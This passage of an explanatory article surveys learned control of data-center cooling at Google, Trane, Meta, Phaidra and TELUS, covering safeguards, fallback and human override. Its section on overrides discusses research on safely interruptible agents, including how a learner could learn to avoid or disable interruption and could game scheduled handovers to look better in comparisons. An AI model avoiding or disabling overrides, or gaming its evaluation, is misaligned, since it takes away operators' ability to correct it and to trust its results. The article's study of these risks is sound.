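Accurate sensors can also miss a problem if they are in the wrong place. Some learned controllers for server rooms treat the whole room as being at one temperature, so they can miss a hot rack. Ullah and colleagues cite a newer method that measures whether each rack stays within its limit.

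### The narrower operating range

Google limited its 2018 system to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, giving up some energy savings. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

A narrower range provides a margin for errors like the one in the thought experiment. If water above 45°F is unacceptable and operators give the controller a limit of 43°F, a supply thermometer that reads 2°F low will let the water reach only 45°F. But when the thermometer is right, the plant cools the water 2°F more than necessary. A range that matches past operation also keeps the plant in conditions for which the networks have plenty of data.

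Good results within a narrow range are only weak evidence that a wider range would be safe. The safety margin may have kept sensor errors or poor predictions from causing harm, so they went unnoticed. Before widening the range, operators would need to check the sensors and test the predictions near the new boundary, as well as consider how long the system has run without an incident.

Zhan and colleagues instead extended their controller's authority by giving it more cooling units to run. The data center's operator first let it run 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. In the early tests, the units still under conventional control could partly compensate for a mistake. Adding units made the room more dependent on the learned controller, but the 25°C threshold stayed the same, so the permitted temperature came no closer to a dangerous one.

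They also limited how fast commands could change, by averaging each one with the previous four. If the controller's setting for a fan jumped from 60 to 80 percent, the command sent to the fan would rise four points every five minutes and reach 80 after 20 minutes. This reduces the effect of a single bad decision but also slows the response to a real surge in heat.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a method that operators could use to see how much energy saving they give up with each boundary. In a budgeted Markov decision process, the learner works out a policy for every level of a limit, and the operator compares the results before choosing one. An operator might find that raising a limit from 43 to 44°F saves 2 percent of cooling energy and that the next degree saves only another half a percent. The operator might then decide that the second increase saves too little to justify the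 smaller safety margin. Gamble and Gao do not publish the boundaries for Google's data centers or figures of this kind.

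## Checks, fallback and human override

Until 2018, operators at Google's data centers helped enforce the limits that protect the plant, because they had to approve each recommendation from the learned system before it took effect.

### From advice to direct control

Operators vetted each recommendation from the 2016 system and made the change themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators had learned some useful practices from the system but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, which led to the 2018 system.

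At 288 decisions a day, an operator who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. Peter Pellerzi, a Google engineer, similarly says in the Google podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that nobody can sit at a control panel and adjust the knobs every two minutes.

When the system only made recommendations, a bad one had no effect if the operator ignored it. The operator might also know something that no sensor recorded, such as a technician's plan to open a pump that afternoon. Under direct control, a command takes effect unless a constraint, an automatic check or a person stops it. Operators still set the limits and watch the system, but they no longer review each change beforehand.

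*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* reports that Joe Kava, Google's vice president of data centers, said managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving AI more control. But their experience was with recommendations that operators reviewed first. If operators rejected any dangerous ones, those never affected the plant, so a clean record from those years is weaker evidence about a system that acts without such review. Neither company post reports how many recommendations operators rejected or why, which would be the best evidence of what human review had prevented.

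### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for direct control and describe most of them in a single phrase each. The faults in the table are inferred from those phrases.

| Safeguard | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | A sensor reading goes over its limit | Harm that no sensor measures or no constraint covers |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | The learned system breaks a constraint while nobody is watching | Damage that happens before the breach shows up |
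| Smooth transfer during failover | Settings jump when control changes hands | An emergency that needs a sudden change |
| Two-layer verification | A command breaks a written limit | A command meets every written limit and still does harm |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The link fails and commands stop arriving | Wrong data arrive on time |
| Uncertainty estimation | The networks disagree about an unfamiliar action | All the networks make the same mistake |
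| Rules and heuristics as backup | The learned system becomes unavailable | Conditions that the rules also handle badly |
| Human override | An operator recognizes a problem that no constraint covers | The problem looks normal or develops too fast |

Several of the eight mechanisms can fail for the same reason. Monitoring, automatic failover and two-layer verification all rely on written constraints, so one missing constraint can weaken all three. A faulty sensor can give false readings to the monitoring, the neural networks and the operator at the same time.

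Some of the safeguards also conflict. Suppose the tower fans are running at 40 percent when the learned system fails, and the rules require 90 percent. A transfer that raises the speed by five percentage points a minute protects the equipment from a sudden change but takes ten minutes, during which water that is already too warm may get warmer. Gamble and Gao do not give a transfer time.

They also don't define the "neutral state". When an operator exits AI mode, the on-site rules take over, but a constraint violation sends the system to a neutral state, which may be the same thing. If the neutral state is a fixed set of cautious settings, the plant is safe only until the load or the weather changes enough to need different ones.

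The 2018 system runs in the cloud, so it depends on its connection to the data center. Old data is harder to detect than a lost connection because it can look current. Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to fill short gaps in a sensor's record with the last reading before the gap, within a time limit that engineers could adjust. This keeps a brief dropout from stopping the controller, but during the gap the controller decides as if that reading had not changed.

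### Two checks on one command

Google's cloud software checks each command against constraints that the data-center operators defined. The local control system at the site then checks the command against its own constraints before carrying it out.

A second check helps less if it misses unsafe commands for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each check misses one unsafe command in 100. If the reasons are unrelated, both checks miss only one in 10,000. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, both miss about one in 200, which is half as many as a single check would miss.

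The cloud and local checks are nearly independent when the fault is in the cloud software or the link. If a bug skipped the cloud check and sent a chiller setpoint of 34°F to a plant that allows 40 to 52°F, the local control system would reject it because its check does not use the cloud's code. It would also reject a command based on the cloud's outdated copy of the limits, if someone had updated the on-site copy.

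A bad sensor can make both checks fail, because both may rely on it. If the supply thermometer reads too low, both could accept water that is warmer than the limit.

If neither list includes a constraint, neither check will catch a violation of it. Such a gap is likely if the same people wrote both lists, or copied one from the other. Gamble and Gao say that operators defined the cloud's list, but they do not say who wrote the local one. If the equipment's manufacturer wrote it, for example, it might cover hazards that the operators had not thought of.

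The local check may also be narrower than the cloud's. The cloud networks predict temperatures, but Gamble and Gao do not say that the local control system predicts anything. If it checks only the command and the current readings, it would pass a command that is within range now but will overheat the water in 20 minutes. The cloud check would then be the only protection against a command's later effects until monitoring detected a breach.

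Physical backups can also fail together when the same conditions strain all of them, so counting backups can overstate protection. In July 2022, during extraordinarily hot weather, several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time in a London data center, and Google had to power down the servers there. Google Cloud's incident report, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), does not mention learned control, so the incident is not evidence for or against the cooling AI.

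### The switch in the Trane trials

Luo and colleagues describe the transfer of control in more detail than Google has for its own sites. The rule-based controller ran each building by default. BCOOLER sent recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the local control system flipped a switch.

Control could return to the rules for several reasons:

- BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance.
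- It produced no action, because of a software bug or because its constraints conflicted.
- Someone at DeepMind, Google or Trane was uncomfortable with its recommendations and turned it off.

After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The same probably applied to automatic shutdowns, though Luo and colleagues state it only for manual ones.

Requiring a person to restore control keeps the rules running until someone decides that BCOOLER is fit to return. With automatic return, if two constraints conflicted whenever the load was between 400 and 450 tons, control could pass back and forth all afternoon and nobody would have to find out why. The drawback of manual return is lost savings. If BCOOLER drops out at 2:00 a.m. and the operator restores it at 8:00, it misses 72 decisions.

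An empty set of actions is easy to handle because the rules can take over at once. A plausible but wrong action triggers the automatic switch to the rules only if it later pushes a measured value far enough past its limit.

Automatic checks caught many problems with the live sensor data, but the team noticed some only by watching BCOOLER closely or by seeing that a failover had taken control from it. Luo and colleagues do not say how often that happened. One of the trials paused in August, for a reason they do not give.

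Because the two controllers ran on alternate days during the trials, each building went back to its rules about 45 times in three months on schedule alone, which kept the backup in regular use. How often the backup rules run at Google's data centers is unknown, and faults in a backup that seldom runs can go unnoticed. Pellerzi gives an example from emergency power. Google staff had planned diesel deliveries on paper, but when they practiced one, they found that a tanker holding about 7,200 gallons could pump out at most 300 a minute. The plan had not included the minimum of 24 minutes for unloading, or the time needed for hoses and gate security.

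### The Simplex architecture

The Trane arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, an older control-engineering design in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a better one that engineers cannot fully verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade industrial software without stopping production. In one example, researchers had found a way to improve a factory's yield and quality, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had shut down the whole process.

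The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. This works badly for upgrades. If one computer out of three runs the new program, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If two run it, they outvote the third even when the new program has a bug. Simplex instead lets the new program control the plant and monitors the plant's behavior. Its two controllers may give different commands, as long as both keep the plant within its safety requirements.

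Software can sometimes check an answer directly. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts it, a simple check confirms that the result is in order, and a slow, verified program takes over if the result is wrong or late. A control command usually can't be checked for correctness this way. Simplex therefore checks whether the command would leave the plant in a condition that the backup can handle, and if so, accepts it without confirming that it is correct.

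Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimized. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions where the secondary one can keep it stable.

For cooling, this means switching early enough for the rules to recover. A rough condition for a water temperature is

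T_switch ≤ T_harm − r × (t_detect + t_recover)

where T_harm is the temperature at which harm begins, r is how fast the water warms, and the two times are how long the plant takes to detect the problem and to bring the temperature back under control. Suppose harm begins at 50°F, the water warms by 0.2°F a minute, detection takes up to 5 minutes and recovery takes 10. The switch has to happen by 47°F. If recovery depends on a chiller that cannot restart for an hour, the same formula gives 37°F, which is colder than any chiller setpoint BCOOLER could choose. No temperature trigger would then be early enough, and the only protection is not to turn the chiller off in the first place.

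Control passed from BCOOLER to the rules after a violation had exceeded the tolerance. Luo and colleagues do not report calculating whether the rules could recover from that point. This was probably acceptable for the two commercial buildings, since slightly warm water mostly makes people uncomfortable. A plant with less time to correct a violation would need the calculation.

The backup also falls short of the Simplex ideal. Sha wants a simple controller that is formally verified, or mathematically proved correct, runs on time and cannot be corrupted by faults in the complex software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise calls for a verified safe controller that gives up performance for predictable behavior. Luo and colleagues report no formal verification of the buildings' rules, which broke the observation constraints about as often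 as BCOOLER did. Years of use are a good reason to trust those rules, but they do not prove that the rules can return the plant to safe operation from every condition in which a learned controller might leave it.

Later research loosens this requirement. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. Hand-written cooling rules could in principle serve as the backup, but someone would still have to build the checks.

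Those checks need a clear boundary between safe and unsafe states. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and treats the design of the switching logic as the key challenge. The BCOOLER team had the same difficulty when facility managers tried to list every unacceptable situation.

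Designs also differ on whether and how the learned controller regains control after a switch to the backup. In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That paper adds a way to return control to the learned controller and to retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control automatically once the system is safe and stable. With Trane's switch, a person decided whether to return control.

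Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi also describe introducing a new controller by first feeding it live data and monitoring its output without letting it affect the system. The controller takes over once its output has settled. Trane could likewise monitor BCOOLER's early recommendations before giving it control. Google's two years of recommendations served a similar purpose, although operators were acting on many of them.

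### Judging an unfamiliar setting in time

Human override only helps if an operator recognizes a problem soon enough, and an efficient setting can look like a mistake. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Jim Gao said the AI had suggested reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, when conventional logic called for increasing it. Pellerzi describes watching the system turn down a chiller and wondering what it was doing. He later saw that slightly faster fans and pumps provided the same cooling for less power. According to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), operators at a Midwestern site found the system's changes during a tornado watch counterintuitive, but looked closer and concluded that they saved energy under the circumstances.

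The system turned out to be right in each of these stories. That may be typical, but people also tend to choose such stories when they describe a successful product. In these cases, operators worked out the reason for a change after it had taken effect, which is slower than vetting it beforehand.

Repeated experiences like these could make operators slower to intervene. Suppose one puzzling setting in a hundred is dangerous. Operators would cancel 99 good decisions if they overrode every puzzling setting, but they would let the dangerous one through if they always waited. To do better than either, they need information that distinguishes the dangerous setting from the rest.

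*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* reports that Google's data-center managers can see how confident the algorithm is about the changes it proposes. But the algorithm can show high confidence in a wrong answer if its networks share an error. A predicted temperature would be easier to test. If the system predicts that the water will peak at 44°F and the water reaches 46°F, the operator knows that something is wrong without having to understand the strategy.

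Some strategies may also take longer to show results than an operator can comfortably wait. Pellerzi says that the system uses weather forecasts and can adjust for conditions two hours ahead. He adds that he is not an expert on the AI, and a two-hour weather forecast does not establish how far ahead the system predicts energy use. But if the system does act on forecast weather, an operator cannot reliably judge its choices from current conditions alone.

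The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill they need to take it over. They are also poorly placed to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Google's design avoids part of this problem because an operator who exits AI mode hands the plant to the rules instead of running it by hand, but the operator still has to decide when to exit.

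The 2022 London failure gives some idea of how long people take to respond when cooling fails. Engineers began assessing possible responses 29 minutes after the first alert and decided to power down the servers about three and a half hours after it. People intervening under pressure can also introduce new faults. Early in the incident, staff mistakenly routed internal traffic away from all three of the region's zones when only one was affected, and they did not correct the error until about six hours after the first alert.

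There appears to be no public record of how often operators have overridden the learned system at Google's sites, or how often it has failed over. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that it was operating safely and dependably, but gave no counts. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether operators catch problems that the automatic checks miss or mostly interrupt good decisions.

### What overrides do to the training data

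An override also changes the data the controller later learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, studies how to keep interruptions from biasing a learning system. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, people shut it down and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

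They call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the training target. Two standard algorithms use

Q-learning: r₀ + γ max Q(s₁, a)

Sarsa: r₀ + γQ(s₁, a₁)

where the maximum is over all actions a, and a₁ is the action that actually came next. If an operator forced a₁, Sarsa includes the effect of the interruption in the value of the earlier action. Q-learning ignores what the operator did and uses the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also show how to repair Sarsa, by replacing a₁ with an action drawn from the learner's own policy.

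Luo and colleagues do not discuss this theory, so applying it to cooling is an inference. BCOOLER's 15-minute target resembles Sarsa's because it includes whatever happens after the first action. Suppose an action would lead to a steady 500 kW, but an operator hands control to the rules after five minutes and the plant then draws 560 kW. The recorded average is 540 kW. If operators usually react this way, the networks learn to predict 540 kW for that action, and the controller may choose an alternative with a prediction of 520 kW.

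That lesson would be useful if the operators were right to intervene, but harmful if they had only been puzzled. The effect on temperature predictions is more worrying. Suppose an action would have let the water rise to 47°F, but an operator intervenes and it peaks at 44°F. The record then shows that the action met the 45°F limit. A controller that learns from such records could treat the action as safe, even though the water stayed within the limit only because operators always intervened.

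Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the controller tries an action 20 times. In 15 cases the water stays at 44°F, and in 5 it heads for 47°F until an operator intervenes. With those 5 deleted, the data would show the action keeping the water at 44°F every time. Luo and colleagues eventually trained BCOOLER only on periods of AI control, but they do not say how they treated 15-minute windows that began under BCOOLER and ended under rule-based control.

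The local control system can cause a similar error without human intervention, because it may change a command before passing it on. If BCOOLER sends a water temperature setpoint of 52°F and the local control system lowers it to 48°F, a log of the original command pairs 52°F with the results of running at 48°F. Luo and colleagues do not say which value they logged. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the software that turned BCOOLER's commands into equipment instructions, so the same command may not always have had the same effect.

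BCOOLER's short window limits the distortion from overrides to actions taken in roughly the ten minutes before each override. Orseau and Armstrong raise the danger that learning systems in general could learn to disable such a switch. BCOOLER could not, because none of its twelve settings affected the switch. At most, it could learn to avoid conditions in which people tended to intervene.

Switching to Q-learning would not automatically bring the theoretical guarantee. The proof assumes that the environment stays fixed and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, but a cooling plant ages, and the learner can't safely try every action in it. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the theory also lets the learner escape some interruptions early on so that it can keep exploring, and makes interruptions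 fully reliable only in the limit. Google's override always takes precedence over the AI, as it should in a working data center.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, and the Trane trials had one every other day. A controller that planned a full day ahead and had the schedule could let the water warm up just before the handover to the rule-based system, which would then use energy to cool it again. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their comparison, so much of that energy would not have counted against the controller. BCOOLER could have gained almost nothing this way because it planned only 15 minutes ahead.

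## How much authority the commercial successors have

Operators need an override only if the software can change equipment, and some of the products that followed Google's system cannot. Suppliers use the same words for all of them, so it helps to separate four levels of authority:

- Read-only: the software reads sensor data and can send nothing to the plant.
- Advisory: the software recommends a change, and a person decides whether to make it.
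- Supervised control: the software sends commands without prior approval, while staff watch it and can take control back.
- Unsupervised control: the software sends commands with nobody routinely watching, and staff respond only to alarms.

Suppose the best cooling-tower setpoint falls from 75°F to 72°F. Read-only software might show that the plant has become less efficient. An advisory system displays the new setpoint, and an operator enters it or ignores it. Under supervised control, the software changes the setpoint itself and an operator sees the change afterward. Under unsupervised control, the software also makes the change, but nobody checks it unless an alarm sounds.

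The scale leaves out how much of the plant the software can change. A controller that adjusts a single airflow setpoint and one that controls every fan in a building may both work under supervision, but the second can do much more damage.

### Google's system since 2018

Google's 2016 system only recommended actions. Gamble and Gao write that its 2018 successor "directly implements the actions" under the supervision of data-center operators. They do not suggest removing the operators later.

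The system's history after 2018 is poorly documented. It ran in "multiple" data centers that year, and there appears to be no later public count. Google's *Environmental Report 2025* mentions "smart temperature and lighting controls" in its passage on energy efficiency, but the phrase could mean learned control or ordinary automation. Google's example of AI making its data centers more efficient is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on large language models. One of AlphaEvolve's solutions for orchestrating the data centers recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

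Other recent publications are no more informative. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), discusses efficiency and which sites should use water or air for cooling, but does not mention learned control. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a page on Google's data-center website, gives the fleet's PUE for 2025 but does not mention the system either. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* credit hardware, software and clean-energy purchases, among other initiatives, with avoiding 58 million tons of emissions.

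Google's silence is only weak evidence that it stopped using the system. A company has little reason to keep announcing eight-year-old control software, and the system may have become a routine part of running the buildings. Google may also have confined it to a few older sites or replaced it.

Trade magazines disagree about how the system works now. Data Centre Magazine wrote in January 2026 that the system "now makes recommendations that human operators review and implement", and that more automation was planned. Four months earlier, AI Magazine (2025) described Google's "autonomous cooling optimisation". Both repeat the savings figures from 2016.

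The January article cites no source, and its description closely matches the 2016 system, including the human review and the plans for later automation. It most likely presents the old arrangement as the current one. Gamble and Gao worked on the system and wrote that direct control had replaced operator review, so their account settles what Google did in 2018. Google engineer Peter Pellerzi's account of watching the system turn down a chiller is also consistent with direct control. An unsourced sentence in a magazine is not good evidence that Google has since gone back to recommendations, although it could have.

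### The partnership with Trane

Gamble and Gao ended their post by suggesting that the technology could work in other industrial settings. The best-documented attempt is BCOOLER, which Luo and colleagues based on the data-center system. Working with Trane gave DeepMind and Google access to plants owned by others.

BCOOLER had supervised control at the two buildings where it saved 9 and 13 percent. It was an unusually large field test. Luo and colleagues note that researchers have tested most reinforcement learning for heating and cooling only in simulation. The exceptions they list include a controller for one room of an office building and another for one floor.

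Over three months, staff from DeepMind, Google and Trane rewrote BCOOLER's constraints, tracked down sensor faults and changed what data the model learned from. The trials therefore do not show that a customer could have run BCOOLER without its inventors. A supplier would have to do similar work at each new building for less money than the system saves there. The trials also do not establish that Google or Trane turned BCOOLER into a product that other owners could buy.

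### Phaidra

Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's announcements, took the idea to market through Phaidra, which first worked with industrial plants and has since turned to AI data centers. In October 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Nvidia, bringing its total funding to $120 million, according to GeekWire. Phaidra says its agents coordinate power, liquid cooling and computing workloads at levels "that exceed the capability of human intuition or hard-coded controls logic", but GeekWire reports no measured saving to support this.

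One of Phaidra's agents handles sudden increases in heat. When an operator starts a large training job, the chips draw much more power within moments, and they slow down if they get too hot. Operators often prevent this by overcooling the building in advance, which wastes energy. Phaidra's agent instead monitors power data and starts extra cooling before the temperature rises, GeekWire reports. Phaidra worked with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-center operator Applied Digital to test and deploy it.

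Control engineers call this feedforward, meaning that the controller responds to the cause of a disturbance instead of waiting for its effect. It could help when load rises suddenly. By a rough calculation, if a group of racks draws 100 kW more and its coolant loop holds 200 liters of water, the water warms by about 7°C a minute until the cooling catches up. A thermostat cannot respond until some of that warming has happened, but a power meter shows the change at once. A supervisor that acted every five minutes, as BCOOLER did, would leave the whole response to the feedback loops below it.

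Speed also limits how much authority people can keep. In the same example, the water would warm by 7°C if an operator took one minute to approve the extra cooling, so an agent that only gave advice would be nearly useless. The agent probably has some form of direct control, but GeekWire gives no details of its limits, its overrides or who supervises it. The endorsements are not independent, since Nvidia is an investor and its chief executive announced the collaboration.

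Phaidra's deployment at Aligned Data Centers, announced in October 2026, has much less authority. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes the product, Prism, as a "read-only intelligence layer". Prism combines readings from the building management and electrical monitoring systems with operating documents. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it is meant to help them spot early signs of a fault and trace the cause.

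Prism has read-only access to the plant, but it also gives guidance to staff, so it belongs at the advisory level. If it wrongly flags a pump as failing and a technician shuts the pump down, the error still affects the plant. The main protection read-only access provides is that the technician has a chance to catch the error first.

Aligned's technology chief, Michael Welch, said such tools "don't replace our teams' expertise". Salivio reports no figures for energy savings or the accuracy of Prism's diagnoses. The deployment doesn't mean that Phaidra has given up on direct control, since diagnosing faults is a different job from choosing setpoints. But a read-only tool is much easier to sell, because a customer can try it across all its sites without putting the cooling at risk.

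### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Among the companies here whose current use is public, Meta has applied learned control most widely. Fans push outside air through its older data centers to cool the servers. Evaporating water cools the air first in hot weather and humidifies it in dry weather. The building management system has separate control loops for temperature, humidity and airflow. In 2021 Meta let a learned controller choose the airflow setpoint in one data-center region, according to its paper *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

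Meta's engineers trained the controller in a simulator instead of on the plant. They built a physics-based model from each building's geometry, materials, equipment and control strategies. The training software starts from conditions recorded at one moment, tries different airflow settings in the simulator, and predicts the resulting conditions and resource use. It then trains a neural network to choose the best-scoring settings in similar conditions. The simulator can also cover weather and server loads that a site has never had, so engineers can train a controller for a new building before it has its own records.

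Meta reports that the pilot cut supply-fan energy by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. Because fan power varies with the cube of airflow, a 20 percent saving needs only about 7 percent less air. The 20 percent covers only the supply fans, so the saving was a much smaller share of the whole building's energy. Meta also shows that the data-center temperature stayed within its specification under the new controller.

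The test design is less clear. Meta plots the learned setpoint against the old system's setpoint for one week, but does not explain how it calculated the averages over the whole pilot. It may have left the old logic running in parallel and compared the two outputs. Both outputs would then reflect the same weather, but the comparison could overstate the saving because the old logic uses the cold-aisle temperature as an input. If the learned controller supplies less air and the aisle warms slightly, the old logic would output a higher airflow setpoint than if it had been in control. Alternating the controllers, as in the Trane trials, avoids this problem.

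By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its existing data centers. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the method has since reached the company's air-cooled sites, but repeats the pilot's figures and gives no result for the fleet. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, so they are not among those sites, though Meta planned in 2024 to use the same method in designing them. Neither account explains who watches the controller or how staff can override it, so "supervised control" is the most likely label but unconfirmed.

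### Learning from records alone

Zhan and colleagues argue that accurate simulators of server rooms are expensive to build, and that controllers trained in them rarely work in real data centers. Meta's rollout is a counterexample, though perhaps an easier case. Meta had the design details of its own buildings, and its controller chose an airflow setpoint. Zhan and colleagues' controller had to set the fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 cooling units in one room, up to 22 settings in all.

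Their method is offline reinforcement learning, in which the controller trains only on stored records. They had about 180,000 five-minute records from one room, covering 20 months, and 140,000 from the other, covering 15 months. Because almost all such records show conventional control, the controller can easily overestimate the value of a setting that nobody has tried.

Zhan and colleagues used two restraints. One penalizes the controller for choosing settings far from those in the records. The other comes from physics. They trained one model, f, to predict how the room changes from one moment to the next, and another, g, to predict the same change in reverse. Training pushes the two toward agreement:

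f(z, a) = −g(z′, a)

where z is a compressed description of the room now, z′ is the same description one step later, and a is the compressed action. If f predicts that a reading will rise by one degree, g should predict a fall of one degree from the later state back to the earlier one. The rule does not require heat to flow backward in the real room. It discourages the models from fitting accidents in the data, and on a small test rig the controller saved more energy with it than without it.

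This controller also has a much longer horizon than BCOOLER's 15 minutes. Its discount factor is 0.99 per five-minute step, so a consequence nearly six hours away still counts half as much as an immediate one.

Before giving a model control, the researchers inspected its recommendations without connecting it to the equipment. The chosen model then ran on a server inside the data center and set the cooling units' fan speeds and valve openings directly every five minutes. This control is more direct than BCOOLER's because it replaces each unit's own feedback loop instead of giving the loop a setpoint. The operator therefore added an important safeguard by releasing only a few units to the model at first.

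The reported savings of 14 to 21 percent come mostly from short comparisons. In one longer test, the learned controller ran four units in one room from June 17 to July 1, 2024, and the conventional controllers ran them from July 2 to 16. The learned controller used less cooling energy per unit of server energy at every level of server load. Comparing similar loads makes the test fairer but does not correct for any change in the temperature of the incoming water between the two periods.

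The team also checked whether the controller had merely moved energy use to the chilled-water pumps. In before-and-after tests in both rooms, the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed about the same when the controller took over, so a large hidden increase in energy use is unlikely. But if the pumps serve many other rooms, a small increase caused by one room would be hard to see.

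### One room at TELUS

The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS developed its system with the Vector Institute, an AI research institute. *A TELUS AI agent approached sustainability like a chess game* (Woods, 2021) describes the first live test, in a small room with one server and one cooling unit. Every minute, the agent chose whether to run the compressor, blow in outside air or do neither. It received the current room temperature and the day's weather forecast, and it revised its plan for the rest of the day after each reading.

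In a simulator, the agent had used 2 to 15 percent less energy than the standard program, partly by letting the room get warmer. The standard program cooled the room by four degrees whenever it neared its upper temperature limit. The agent let the temperature rise almost to the limit and held it there with short bursts of cooling. Like BCOOLER's warmer water, this saves energy by leaving less margin below the limit, so it depends on an accurate thermometer.

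BCOOLER could not have learned the agent's other tactic, which Woods describes only in the simulator. On a day with a hot afternoon in the forecast, the agent started blowing in outside air at about 5:00 a.m., when the room was already cool, and continued until mid-afternoon. Running the fan early used extra energy, but it saved more energy hours later by delaying the need for the compressor, which uses far more.

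Woods reports that the live test confirmed the simulated results, but gives no measurements from it. TELUS's *Using AI for good* (2022) later reported almost 12 percent less electricity use a year in a small data center, without explaining the baseline or the length of the test, or making clear whether the figure refers to total electricity or to cooling alone. TELUS estimates that cooling takes 40 percent of the energy at its network sites. If the pilot room was typical, a 12 percent cut in total electricity would require a 30 percent cut in cooling. A 12 percent cut in cooling alone would reduce the total by about 5 percent.

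TELUS and the Vector Institute released the algorithm as open-source software, so other companies can study how it makes decisions. The release doesn't include the records they would need to check the saving.

The table places each system on the scale. "Probably" marks cases where the company describes automatic action but not supervision.

| System | What the software can change | Authority |
|---|---|---|
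| Google, 2016 | nothing directly | advisory |
| Google, 2018 | cooling settings at multiple sites | supervised control |
| Google, 2026 | unpublished | unknown |
| BCOOLER trials | chiller-plant settings at two buildings | supervised control |
| Phaidra's liquid-cooling agent | liquid cooling, details unpublished | probably supervised control |
| Phaidra's Prism at Aligned | nothing directly | advisory |
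| Meta | airflow at its air-cooled sites | probably supervised control |
| Zhan and colleagues | fans and valves in two server rooms | supervised control |
| TELUS pilot | one cooling unit | supervised control |

None of these companies documents unsupervised control, but some may practice it. Whether control is supervised depends on how closely staff watch the system, and companies rarely publish that.

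### What has slowed adoption

Google's result has been famous for a decade, but Ullah and colleagues conclude that for learned cooling "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication." Better algorithms would remove only some of the obstacles to deployment.

Each site needs its own engineering. BCOOLER needed more than 80 written constraints and a hand-checked set of sensors. Meta's method replaces some of that work with a simulator, but someone has to configure the simulator for each building. Zhan and colleagues' method needs no simulator, but it does need operating records from the site and a map of which sensors are near which cooling units. They also suggest collecting new data and retraining every few months. A company like Meta can reuse its work across many similar buildings, while a supplier whose customers all have different plants has to repeat much more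 of it.

Getting access to the controls is partly an organizational problem. At TELUS, the data scientist Ivey Chiu said the team had to work through the network's various owners "to even get access to that room", which had one server. Network operations, building operations and the company's data and trust office all had to understand the project and approve it. In a commercial data center, the people who want to test the software may also work for a different company from those responsible for an outage. Zhan and colleagues had permission to use only two rooms, and they tested rival algorithms on their own small rig because those algorithms might not have been safe enough for the real data center.

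Operators may also be right to refuse to hand over control, even to a very reliable controller. Meta (2022) warned that experimenting on any part of a live data center is risky because a single miscalculation could cause a power loss. The possible gain is often small by comparison. In one of Zhan and colleagues' rooms, the controller saved about 7 kW, or some 61,000 kWh over a year, worth about $6,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh. The same room contained servers drawing more than 600 kW, and overheating them even once could cost more than many years of savings.

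A buyer can't easily estimate the gain beforehand either, because savings at one site may reveal little about another, as Uptime Institute warns. Running a trial to find out requires most of the engineering and all of the access that made the buyer hesitate. Advisory tools avoid part of this problem because the supplier can connect to the data, show what the tool would have done and ask for control later, much as Google did between 2016 and 2018.

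The plants are also changing. A site that replaces air cooling with liquid cooling can't rely on its old records to train a controller, and a new building has no records. Simulators are more useful in both cases, if engineers can model the new equipment accurately before it has run for long.

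## What would justify trusting such an optimizer

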